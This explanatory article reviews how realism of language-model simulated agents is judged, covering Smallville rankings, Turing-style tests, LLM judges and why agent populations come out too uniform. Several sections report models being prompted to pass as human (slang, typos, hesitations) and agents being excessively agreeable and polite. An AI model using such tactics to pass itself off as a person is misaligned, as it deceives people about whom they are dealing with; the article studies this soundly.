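# Believable behaviour in simulated agents: how realism is judged and why agent populations come out too alike

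## What it means for a simulated person to be realistic

A simulated agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, prompted to act as one particular person. The prompt may give only an age, a job and a home town, or it may include pages of biography and a running record of what the agent has done. Game designers want characters who can hold unscripted conversations. Trainers want a difficult customer or patient for staff to practise on. Survey researchers can test a draft question on simulated respondents before they pay for real ones, and designers of online communities can fill a mock-up with simulated users and watch what happens. Some simulated populations are large. One run of *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies over time, has 19,235 agents and needs about 275,000 calls to a language model to cover fifteen time steps.

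Everyone in this list wants "realistic" agents, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Suppose a researcher simulates a village of twenty people, including a shopkeeper, a schoolteacher and a retired fisherman, and asks each of them to describe yesterday. The shopkeeper got up at seven, had a light breakfast, worked through the morning, chatted with a neighbour over lunch, took a walk and read a little before bed. The schoolteacher, the fisherman and all the others describe nearly the same day. Each account is plausible on its own, but the twenty together are not, because people with such different lives wouldn't all spend the day the same way.

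### How a simulated agent is built

The agents in a simulated village usually share one language model. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), most simulations use an already trained model without changing its internals and open a separate session for each agent. The text given to each session makes one agent the shopkeeper and another the schoolteacher.

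Part of that text is the persona, a written description of the person the model is to play. The best-known example comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), in which each of the twenty-five agents in a small game town called Smallville has a one-paragraph persona. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists which neighbours he knows and how well. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

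Many survey simulations stop at the persona: the researcher supplies a description and a question, and the model returns an answer. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) distinguishes this line of work from a second one, in which each agent runs in a loop of observing, remembering, reflecting, planning and acting. An agent of the second kind needs a memory, and the memory soon outgrows what fits into a prompt, so the program has to choose. In Smallville it keeps a list of plain sentences with time stamps ("the refrigerator is empty") and gives each one a score:

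score = recency + importance + relevance

The program first rescales recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, or about 11% a game day. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new; tidying a room gets a 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that encode their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. It then puts as many of the top-scoring memories as will fit into the prompt.

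Two further steps, reflection and planning, use this store. Reflection, as Park and colleagues call it, starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a game day. The program gives the model the latest hundred records and asks for three questions that those records could answer. It then gathers memories relevant to each question, asks the model for conclusions, and files those as new memories. In planning, the model sketches the day in five to eight blocks, then fills in the hours, then stretches of five to fifteen minutes. Park and colleagues explain that without a plan, the student Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. Each lunch would be believable on its own, but eating all three would not. The twenty villagers have the same problem as a group, because each is believable alone but they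 are not believable together.

Simulated agents also need an environment to act in. Smallville's is ordinary game software that tracks where everyone is and the state of objects, such as whether the stove is on, and gives each agent a description of what is nearby. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, used in Google DeepMind's software library Concordia. When a character attempts something, a separate entity called the Game Master determines the result, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game. The Game Master can itself run on a language model, and the designer can hard-code as much or as little of the world as she likes.

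Finally, a simulation needs a rule for who acts when. In a Smallville conversation, two agents alternate until one ends it. Concordia offers three schemes: all agents act at once, like traders submitting orders to a market; they take turns, as in dialogue; or each acts whenever it chooses, as people do on social media.

If the twenty villagers share a model and an environment, and start with no memories beyond their personas, then at the start they differ only in the paragraph that describes each of them. A researcher can write twenty vivid and varied personas and still get very little *heterogeneity*, which means the differences in behaviour that the members of a population actually show. Taillandier and colleagues warn against inferring varied behaviour from varied profiles. One reason varied personas may produce similar behaviour is the *average persona*, a model's tendency to give typical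 responses whoever it is playing.

### From cartoon characters to social science

The idea of a believable agent is older than language models and came from animation. Joseph Bates brought it into artificial intelligence in *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994). He described a believable character as one that "provides the illusion of life" and so lets the audience suspend its disbelief. Such a character need not be honest or reliable. Bates credited Disney's animators with great strides toward creating this illusion. He worked on the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University, which set out to build dramatic worlds that a user could enter. Its products included animated creatures called Woggles, which had their own goals and emotions.

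The project did not aim to model human psychology accurately. One of its papers, *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, proposes giving up "psychological reality" in exchange for tools flexible enough for artists. In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999) gives Bugs Bunny as an example of a character who is believable but not realistic. He thinks the audience's perception determines whether a character succeeds, and that it makes no sense to measure a character without considering the audience.

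He also insists that personality is "about the unique and specific, not the general". An author shaped each Oz character by hand to express a personality they already had in mind. Creating a village of twenty would have meant doing this twenty times, and an author who gave all twenty the same day would have noticed. The Oz researchers could therefore judge characters one at a time without missing much. A language model removes the need to write each character by hand, so this kind of repetition can go unnoticed.

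Video games added another sense of "believable". Following an earlier paper by Livingstone, Tencé and Buche (2010) note in *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented Toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games* that a believable game agent may be one that plays its role well, or one that an observer cannot distinguish from a human player. The BotPrize, a yearly contest described in MIT Technology Review's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009), used the second sense and challenged entrants to build a bot that could pass for human. People and bots fought each other in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, and each player carried an extra "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot.

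Two bots shared the prize in 2012. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012), both reached a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%. The Texas team had made its bot's aim worse during fast movement and at long range, and had it chase particular opponents even when that was unwise, as people with a grudge do. The bots' higher ratings suggest that the judges had expectations about how humans play, and that the bots met them better than the humans did.

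To avoid relying on judges, Tencé and Buche proposed recording how people and bots behave, for instance how sharply a character turns from one moment to the next, and computing the distance between the two records. This is a different standard because it compares bots with how people behave rather than with how an observer expects people to behave.

Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, argues that the accuracy a model needs depends on its purpose, such as prediction, training, entertainment, education or discovery. A simulator for training a supertanker's crew has to be faithful, while a model for discovering a general principle does better if it is simple. His example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which a family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours are of a different type, and sharply segregated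 neighbourhoods form anyway. Schelling's families have no daily routines, conversations or personalities, and they did not need to be believable for the model to serve its purpose.

This tradition did care about differences between individuals. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, puts heterogeneity first among the features of agent-based models, the family of simulations to which Schelling's belongs. Economists often work with one "representative agent" who stands in for everybody, whereas agent-based modellers represent every individual and let individuals differ in wealth, preferences, memories, social ties and much else. They aim to explain a large-scale pattern by growing it from the bottom up. Epstein adds that growing a pattern isn't enough to explain it. For example, simulated ancient settlers might reach the right settlement sites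 while stumbling around backward and blindfolded.

Agents built on language models resemble the Oz characters in having names, moods and conversations, and many researchers want to use them as Epstein used his agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues divide the users of such systems into Dramatists, who want a good story; Simulationists, who want a faithful model of some real process; and Evaluationists, who want a fair test for comparing AI systems. They argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well, because a rule that steers events toward a satisfying story damages the causal consistency that Simulationists need. Taillandier and colleagues similarly argue that narrative plausibility is most of what a serious game requires, but that it doesn't justify explanations or forecasts of real people's behaviour.

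### Four questions in one word

Back in the village, someone who asks whether the villagers are realistic could be asking any of four things.

The first is whether an agent's behaviour seems plausible for the person it portrays. This is *believability*, roughly as the Oz researchers meant it. An observer who knows the fisherman's persona reads his account and finds nothing jarring. All twenty villagers pass this test, as long as the observer reads their accounts one at a time.

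*Human-likeness* means that a person, or a classifier (a program that has learned to sort examples into kinds), can't tell the agent's output from a human's. An agent can be believable without being human-like, or human-like without being believable. The fisherman's account might suit a fisherman but still be recognisably artificial, because real people asked about yesterday tend to say "not much" or wander off into a complaint. If the account instead read exactly like a bored office worker's, it would fool a judge who didn't know it was supposed to portray a fisherman. The result also depends on how much the judge reads, since a villager who passes for human alone may not do so when the judge reads twenty in a row.

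*Individual fidelity* is how closely an agent matches the specific person it represents. It can be judged only if that person exists, so it doesn't apply to a fisherman the researcher invented. If the fisherman represents an actual resident who kept a diary, the researcher can compare the agent with the diary. She may find that an agent that is plausible and passes for human gets nearly everything about the resident wrong.

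The last kind of realism, *distributional realism*, is how closely the spread of behaviour across the simulated village matches the spread across a real one. It can't be judged from one villager's account. Suppose ten people in the real village get up at five and ten get up at nine, while all the simulated villagers get up at seven. The average is seven in both villages. But the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 4 in the real village (each person is two hours from seven, and two squared is four) and 0 in the simulated one. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), which compares simulated with human populations, includes the ratio of the two variances among its measures. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. The simulated village scores 0, so it is an extreme case of a *homogeneous population*, one whose members differ much less than the people they represent. A council that used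 the simulation to schedule the morning bus would run it at half past seven, too late for the people who get up at five and too early for those who get up at nine.

Individual fidelity and distributional realism can even conflict. In a second simulated village, ten agents get up at five and ten at nine, but the program assigns the times at random. The spread now matches the real one exactly. On average, though, half the agents have the right time and half are off by four hours, so the mean error is two hours, the same as when everyone got up at seven. If the researcher squares the errors before averaging, as is common, the random village has an error of 8 and the village where everyone gets up at seven has an error of only 4. A researcher who knows little about the individuals and builds agents to minimise squared error on them will therefore tend to produce twenty people who get up at seven.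 *MetaPersona* (2026) reports individual accuracy and distributional fit separately so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on the other.

Even if the random village has the right amount of variety, it may attach that variety to the wrong people. In the real village, the early risers might work at the harbour and the late risers at the hotel, and each group might have its own company and opinions. Such differences between individuals, groups and communities within one society are called *social differentiation*. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) therefore requires simulated shoppers' decisions to match those of real shoppers among buyers and non-buyers separately, because errors in the two groups can cancel out in the total. *MetaPersona* likewise checks whether the simulation preserves known relationships between people's traits and their answers.

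Even a village that passed all of these tests could produce the right behaviour through the wrong reasoning. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, point out that many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same behaviour, so matching behaviour does not establish matching reasoning. A real fisherman may get up at five because forty years at sea have left him unable to sleep any later, while the simulated one may do so because the word "fisherman" appears in its persona. The researcher cannot use this agreement to predict what the simulated fisherman will do if his persona is rewritten to say that he has moved inland and taken a job at a bank.

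## Experiments with human judges

Whether an agent is believable or passes for human depends on an observer, so the obvious test is to ask people. Some experiments show judges an agent's answers and ask how well they suit the character. Others mix human and machine text and ask judges to tell which is which.

### Ranking the residents of Smallville

The best-known experiment on believability is Park and colleagues' 2023 study of Smallville, which is now dated. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI still offered GPT-4 by invitation only, and simulating two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

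Park and colleagues wanted to know whether stored observations, reflections and plans each made the agents more believable. They had seen cases where reflection clearly helped. In one, they asked Klaus, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. The version of Klaus with only observations chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The version that also had reflections chose Maria, who shared his enthusiasm for research.

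The researchers let the simulation run for two game days and then interviewed the agents to test five abilities, with five questions for each. The questions tested self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), planning ("What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"), reactions to small emergencies ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and reflection, such as which recent acquaintance the agent would like to see more of, and why.

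Each agent's questions got five sets of answers. One came from the full agent and three from cut-down versions that couldn't use some or all of the stored memories. The last came from a crowdworker, someone paid to do small online tasks, who watched a replay of the agent's two days, looked through its memories and answered in its voice.

One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life, with access to everything in its memory. Each evaluator then read all five answers to one question of each kind and ranked the five sources from most to least believable.

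Park and colleagues turned these rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method that Xbox Live has used to rank video game players. It extends the Elo system from chess to games with more than two players. Each evaluator's ranking counts as one game among five players, who all start with the same rating. After each game, high finishers gain points and low finishers lose them, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. At the end, each player has a mean rating, μ, and an uncertainty, σ.

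A single rating means little, but the gap between two ratings implies a chance of winning. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, with a standard deviation called β. Leaving ties aside, the chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By default β is 25/6, or about 4.17. Park and colleagues probably kept the default settings, since their five ratings average 25.3 and the default starting rating is 25.

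On that assumption, we can calculate how often an evaluator should prefer the full agent (μ = 29.89, σ = 0.72) to the version with no access to its memory at all (μ = 21.21, σ = 0.70). The gap between their means is 8.68, and dividing it by the square root of 34.72 + 0.52 + 0.49, or 5.98, gives 1.45. About 93% of a bell curve lies below 1.45, so an evaluator should prefer the full agent about 93% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the last column.

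| Who answered | Rating | Chance that the full agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | 88% |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom rows as an effect size of 8.16, or eight standard deviations, which overstates it. An effect size of this kind, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual cases. The individual cases here are single judgments by evaluators. But TrueSkill's σ is the uncertainty about a rating, and it shrinks from its starting value as rankings come in, even if the evaluators go on disagreeing with each other. (The published values of σ would actually give a d of about 12, so it's unclear where 8.16 comes from.)

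If judgments were eight standard deviations apart, the version without memory would beat the full agent about once in 250 million comparisons. The ratings imply that it wins about once in fourteen. Dividing the gap by β gives an effect of about 2, which is still very large. However, β is a setting of the method and was not estimated from the evaluators' answers.

The order in the table doesn't depend on any of this. A standard test on the raw ranks found significant differences between every pair of conditions except the bottom two (the crowdworkers and the agents without memory).

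The crowdworkers were impersonating game characters whom they knew only from a replay, so the table doesn't show that the agents were more believable than people answering as themselves. To check quality, the first author read each worker's answer to one question, about a typical weekday, and had other workers redo four of the twenty-five sets. Park and colleagues say they wanted a basic level of competence to compare with and didn't mean the workers to represent the best that people can do. This was a low bar, since the workers did not score significantly higher than an agent with no memories.

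The interview ranking also partly measures whether an agent can look up its own records. An agent with no access to its plans has to invent an answer when asked what it will be doing at ten o'clock tomorrow, and the evaluator can check that answer against the stored plan. Looking up records matters for believability, but it's a different skill from talking like a pharmacist. The ranking is also relative, so the winner may still make odd mistakes. One full agent, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the man who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*.

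Park and colleagues also studied the two game days directly. They had given one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. Twelve others heard about it, and five of those came. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300. But the agents showed a different kind of fault by being too polite and too cooperative, possibly because of instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Mei greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good to talk. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no, and when someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

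An evaluator would have had trouble noticing anything wrong with that answer, because Isabella's memories contain the conversations about Shakespeare, which make her interest look well founded. Her interests had drifted toward her neighbours', but an evaluator who watched only Isabella could not have compared her with them.

### Telling people from machines

The Smallville evaluators knew who each character was supposed to be. Judges can also assess human-likeness without knowing about a character, by deciding only whether a person or a machine produced the text. Such tests are modelled on the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test. In it, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

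*Social Simulacra* (2022), an earlier project with Park as first author, included an early version of this test for online communities. GPT-3 wrote forum discussions, and judges correctly identified them as machine-written 59% of the time, according to Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) in *The Collective Turing Test*. They point out a weakness similar to the one in Smallville. Crowdworkers had written the human discussions for the experiment, so the judges were comparing GPT-3 with people pretending to be forum users.

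*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments in which the people being questioned answered as themselves. An interrogator held two text chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which was the person. An interrogator who guessed would choose the machine half the time. Three AI systems, given suitable prompts, were chosen as the person at least half the time, and in some cases interrogators chose the machine significantly more often than the real person.

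How often GPT-4.5 passed as human depended largely on its prompt. In results from 2025, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but in only 36% when it was given a minimal instruction to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people.

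This persona, unlike John Lin's in Smallville, was meant to help the model pass for human. An introverted young person writes briefly and casually, which interrogators don't expect of a machine. Nobody checked whether GPT-4.5 portrayed such a person well. Giving the same prompt to every agent in a simulated town would improve each agent's chance of passing for human, but it would also make them all introverted young people who use slang.

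Bouleimen and colleagues tested whole discussions instead of conversations, and this time the human discussions were real. They chose threads from December 2023 on the discussion site Reddit so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They had a model replace every human comment with one of about the same length, and they kept the pattern of who replied to whom. A fresh copy of the model wrote each comment from the post and the comments so far. They prompted it to behave like a Reddit user but gave it no persona. Judges saw the real and artificial threads side by side, with identical usernames and profile pictures, and picked the one they thought was human.

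After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgments from 203 participants. The judges were right 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the artificial thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, had written it.

One of the two threads is always human, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The models' 39% success in fooling people is therefore close to the 50% they would get if judges could see no difference. If judges recognise the human thread in some share k of the pairs and guess in the rest, they will be right in k + (1 − k)/2 of the pairs. Setting this equal to 0.61 gives k = 0.22, so the judges did as well as if they had recognised the human thread in 22% of pairs and guessed in the others. The figure is 32% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama 3.

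Even the result for Llama 3 is probably not due to chance. If the judgments were split about evenly between the two models, each percentage is based on about 600 judgments and has a standard error of about two percentage points. The 56% would then be about three standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

Bouleimen and colleagues also compare their 39% with a 30% threshold "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". But Turing offered that number as a forecast. He thought that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions, and *Understanding Is a Process* notes that he expected machines to reach this level by 2000. The 30% threshold makes little sense as a pass mark, because judges would still identify the machine 70% of the time, far more often than by guessing. Jones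 and Bergen use 50%, the rate at which interrogators can no longer tell the difference.

### Tests with newer systems

Companies test automated customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them, but the usual simulated customers are far too helpful. They stay patient and give all their details at once. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a remedy in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas. The method scores each version of the program on how human its customers look to a classifier and on how well a group of them covers the range of behaviour in real conversations.

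The personas this process produces are mostly instructions for how the simulated customer should behave, such as to leave the order number out of the opening message, to answer only one question at a time, or to type in lower case and send several short fragments in a row. The characters include a distracted commuter, a sceptic who worries about privacy and a forgetful elderly person.

In the final test, sixteen annotators read transcripts of customers talking to the same automated assistant. They didn't know whether each customer was a real person, the ordinary simulator or the new one, and they labelled each as human, bot or not sure. They judged the new simulator's customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the ordinary simulator's customers.

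When annotators judge one transcript at a time, the benchmark is how often they call real people human. A rate of 50% has no special meaning, because they can call every transcript human, and they may well lean that way. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game, *Human or Not?*, that shows such a lean. Its players had two-minute chats and were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot.

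The test was too small to show that simulated customers are as convincing as real ones, even though their scores were nearly identical (80.4% and 80.0%). It used 87 different conversations, so each percentage rests on about 29 if they were split evenly. A test of that size could easily miss a difference of ten points in either direction. The improvement over the ordinary simulator is much larger than that and is statistically significant.

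Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked whether the success of language models in Turing tests depends on testing them in English. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, which is rarer in training data and has an everyday spoken form that differs a lot from the written standard. In May 2026, each of 36 participants questioned another participant and the model, and saw both answers side by side. The researchers had the model write its own role prompt so that a pass wouldn't merely reflect their own skill at writing prompts.

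They measured the result with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means the judges are always right, and 0 means they do no better than chance. In their final assessments, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed with a ratio of 1/36, or about 0.03. With so few games, though, the true ratio could plausibly lie between about −0.30 and 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong.

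Judges seem to do better when they listen. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used recorded spoken dialogues, they were right 73% of the time overall and 84% of the time on conversations between a person and a machine. They misjudged about 30% of the dialogues between two people, so here too real people often failed to pass for human.

Di Maio and colleagues report a similar score of 72% for text, from three-minute chats in which 17 people were placed in groups of four with language models. The models were small, and by default they sent many more messages than people did and made them more than three times as long as the human average of 5.3 words. The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds, because half of the participants the judges picked as human were AI systems. If the score counts individual labels, a judge who called everyone in the group an AI would have done equally well.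 Di Maio and colleagues say they counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, but a score of 72% by that strict standard is hard to reconcile with so many wrong picks.

In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. Its six tasks include conversation, describing pictures, associating words and predicting where people will look in an image. They report that the gap between AI systems and people is narrowing. The range of tasks is useful because a system that chats convincingly may still associate words in ways that people don't.

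### What judges look for

After the Reddit experiment, Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had spotted the artificial threads. They analysed the answers of the 58 who had chosen correctly at least 80% of the time. More than four fifths mentioned style. Complaints about formality (unnatural, professional or robotic writing) and tone (no sarcasm, irony or humour) were prominent. The more common of the two came up in 49% of answers, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which it was. About 19% mentioned conformity, meaning a lack of personality and too much agreement with other users. Excessive politeness and repetitive language each came up in 14% of answers.

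These match what Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville, so they probably reflect real features of the models of that period. But choosing the most successful judges doesn't guarantee reliable cues. Each participant judged about six pairs, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 participants had had a 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 would have reached that score by luck. The actual group of 58 is only slightly larger, so many of its members may have had no special skill.

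About 14% of the judges cited greater length as a sign that a comment was artificial, although the experiment had matched the lengths. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the artificial comments convey less in the same number of words and so feel longer. If so, these judges were responding to a real difference but had misidentified it.

In the Finnish test, judges who tried to identify the human by the use of colloquial Finnish were usually wrong. Sixteen of the judges cited this cue, in 23 rounds altogether, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player said not to worry so much about what others think, in casual Finnish with a comma missing. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the casual answer as the human's because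 of its style, but the model had written it.

Across all rounds in which judges relied on language, the identification ratio was −0.35, well below chance. They did somewhat better (0.14) when they relied on memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life, but judges who did this were less confident in their final answers.

Segersven and Henttonen add a comparison with older research in which people tried to pass as members of groups they didn't belong to. In that research, language was the most reliable cue, because human impostors tend to get a community's way of speaking slightly wrong. Judges who rely on the same cue with language models are testing what the models do best. In an earlier Turing test with rock climbers, which Segersven also worked on, the model got the slang and the facts of climbing right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.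 Someone who had never climbed might not have noticed, so a researcher who simulates a particular community should probably recruit judges from it.

Cues also go out of date quickly, because a prompt writer who knows them can use them to make a model seem human. In Di Maio and colleagues' chats, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models, so mistakes were a reasonable sign of a person. But one of the persona programs in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes typing errors among its traits. The role prompt in the Finnish test told the model to use incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and to avoid lists and overly balanced arguments.

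Judges' beliefs about who produced a text also affect their other opinions of it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written them, and said how far they agreed. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and length, typing errors and words like "I" influenced their guesses. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Ratings of believability could be biased in the same way, since an evaluator who suspects that a machine is behind the fisherman may find his account of the day less plausible than the same words from a neighbour.

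### What one judge can see

Better cues and better-informed judges would make all of these tests more accurate, but they wouldn't show whether a population is too uniform. Adding judges wouldn't either, if each still saw only one agent. Each Smallville evaluator watched one agent out of twenty-five. In the Finnish test, the model played all 36 games from the same role prompt, as a student or working adult between 18 and 35, while the people who had signed up were aged 19 to 65. No judge had reason to find a single young Finnish respondent odd. Only someone who read all the games together could have noticed that the model played nobody but young Finns.

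A Reddit thread gives a judge a little more evidence, because it contains several simulated users. The judges who complained of too much agreement and repetitive language were noticing a lack of variety within a thread, but nobody asked them to compare one artificial thread with another. Judges did better with eight comments than with one, but with sixteen their accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because they had lost concentration.

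Judges could see the problem if an experiment showed them several agents at once and asked about the group. In the village where half the real residents get up at five and half at nine, five randomly chosen residents will all give the same hour only about 6% of the time. Five simulated residents always will, because they all get up at seven. Judges would still need a rough idea of how much real villagers differ, and their intuition about that may be poor.

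The simulated customers show that a population can convince judges and still differ from the people it represents. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares simulated customers with real ones on nineteen features of their messages, such as length, politeness and how often they push back. An overlap of 100% would mean that every value of a feature was equally common in both groups. The ordinary simulator averages 56%. The new one averages 79%, and annotators took its customers for human as often as they did real people. That average treats the features one at a time, and the overlap for all nineteen in combination can't be higher.

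## Automatic judges and classifiers

Human judges are slow and expensive, and each one reads only a few agents' output, so researchers with thousands of simulated days or conversations to score often replace them with language models or classifiers. A language model can rate both believability and human-likeness, as a human observer can. A classifier is trained to separate human text from simulated text, so its accuracy shows only whether the two sets of texts differ in some way that a program can learn.

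### Asking a language model

In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Smallville agents to make them cheaper to run. In the full town of twenty-five, their version used 43% as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as the original. To check that the agents were still convincing, they had GPT-4 rate whether a person or an AI had produced records of the agents' activities and conversations, on a five-point scale where 5 is most human. The original agents scored 3.13 for activities and 3.97 for dialogue, and the cheaper ones scored 3.21 and 4.01. GPT-4 marked the activities down mainly because the agents planned their days in too much detail, minute by minute.

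*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) used the same kind of scale for a simulation of 1,000 people in Tokyo. GPT-4o-mini ran the agents, and GPT-4o judged 20,000 outputs from each system compared. CitySim's agents, which have needs, long-term goals and beliefs about places, scored 4.37 for daily activities, while agents built on the Smallville design scored 3.11. Another test, which the paper calls "Pairwise Human Preferences", used GPT-4o rather than people to compare pairs of daily routines for naturalness, coherence and plausibility.

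Neither paper reports what its judge would give real people, so it's hard to say how good 4.37 is. An actual Tokyo office worker might get 4.9 or 4.1. *MirrorBench* (2026) includes a control for this problem, in which the judge compares a human conversation with itself. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does without a rating scale. Claude Sonnet 5 sees one human session and one simulated session, in both orders, and has to pick the human one or declare a tie. The score is

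|P − 0.5|

where P is the share of human verdicts, so 0 means that the judge can't tell them apart. Seeming more human than people do also counts as an error. GPT-4.5, which human interrogators took for the person in 73% of games, would score 0.23 by this measure.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the judge also sees a user's past behaviour and assesses which of two replies that user wrote. This shifts the test from human-likeness toward resemblance to a particular person, because a reply that anyone could have written should score poorly.

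Most judges still score one output or one pair at a time, so, like the Smallville evaluators, they miss sameness across a larger set of outputs. Yu and colleagues ran their three-person town repeatedly and found that the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. GPT-4's ratings couldn't reflect this, because a routine activity such as brushing one's teeth looks just as human when it is repeated. When Bougie and Watanabe removed the personas from their agents, the agents converged on "a bland, homogenized pattern" and the activity score fell to 3.60. Removing the agents' needs instead lowered the score to 3.55, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which change had made the population uniform.

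Liu, Li and Ma (2025) compared agents with people in *GATSim*, a simulation of urban travel. Five participants each played agents' roles in ten traffic scenarios, and OpenAI's o1 judged whether the person's response or the agent's was more realistic. The agent won 23 times, the person won 20 times, and 7 cases were ties. Liu and colleagues report a 92% probability that the agents do at least as well as people. They seem to have counted the ties as successes for the agents, since 30 successes in 50 give 92% if every success rate is equally likely beforehand. Counting the ties for the people instead gives a 71% probability that people do at least as well as the agents.

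The participants were impersonating someone else, as the Smallville crowdworkers were, and they struggled with how much background they had to read. The judge's criteria also included coherent reasoning. One agent responds to a nine-minute wait for a train by noting "potential variability in transit reliability today" and moves a museum visit to 12:45. A judge that rewards coherence may score this above a real commuter's complaint, but I doubt many human observers would find it more realistic.

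### Agreement with human raters

Both Yu et al. and Bougie and Watanabe justify their choice of judge by citing a 2023 paper by Chiang and Lee, which found that language models could evaluate text about as well as experts. This is weak support because agreement between models and experts varies a great deal with the task.

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty-five agents in a small town lasting emotions, so that an argument in the morning could affect a conversation in the afternoon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each rated from 0 to 10 how believable the behaviour was, meaning human-like, natural and consistent with the persona. Linguists rated a subset using the same instructions, to check their agreement with the models on this task.

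Fu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On believability, alpha was 0.806 among the three linguists and 0.732 with Claude added as a fourth rater. The second figure is good, but it is a little higher than Claude's own agreement with the linguists, because three of the six pairs of raters are pairs of linguists. Across all the qualities they rated, the average correlation was 0.940 among the linguists and 0.805 with Claude included.

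The three judges ranked the agents similarly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.9, but their scores differed. Claude gave agents running on the Chinese model Qwen3 a believability score of 5.9, while DeepSeek gave them 8.0. All three scored GPT-5.2's agents as more believable with the emotion system and GPT-4o-mini's as less believable, but their estimates of the improvement for GPT-5.2 ranged from 35% to 85%.

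*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity in steps to make it write less like an assistant and more like a user. People and GPT-5 Mini both gave higher average scores at each step. But on one of the three aspects of style, people gave the strongest setting 3.32 out of 5, while GPT-5 Mini gave it only 1.50. A judge like this can help a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but its score isn't a reliable measure of how human-like an agent is.

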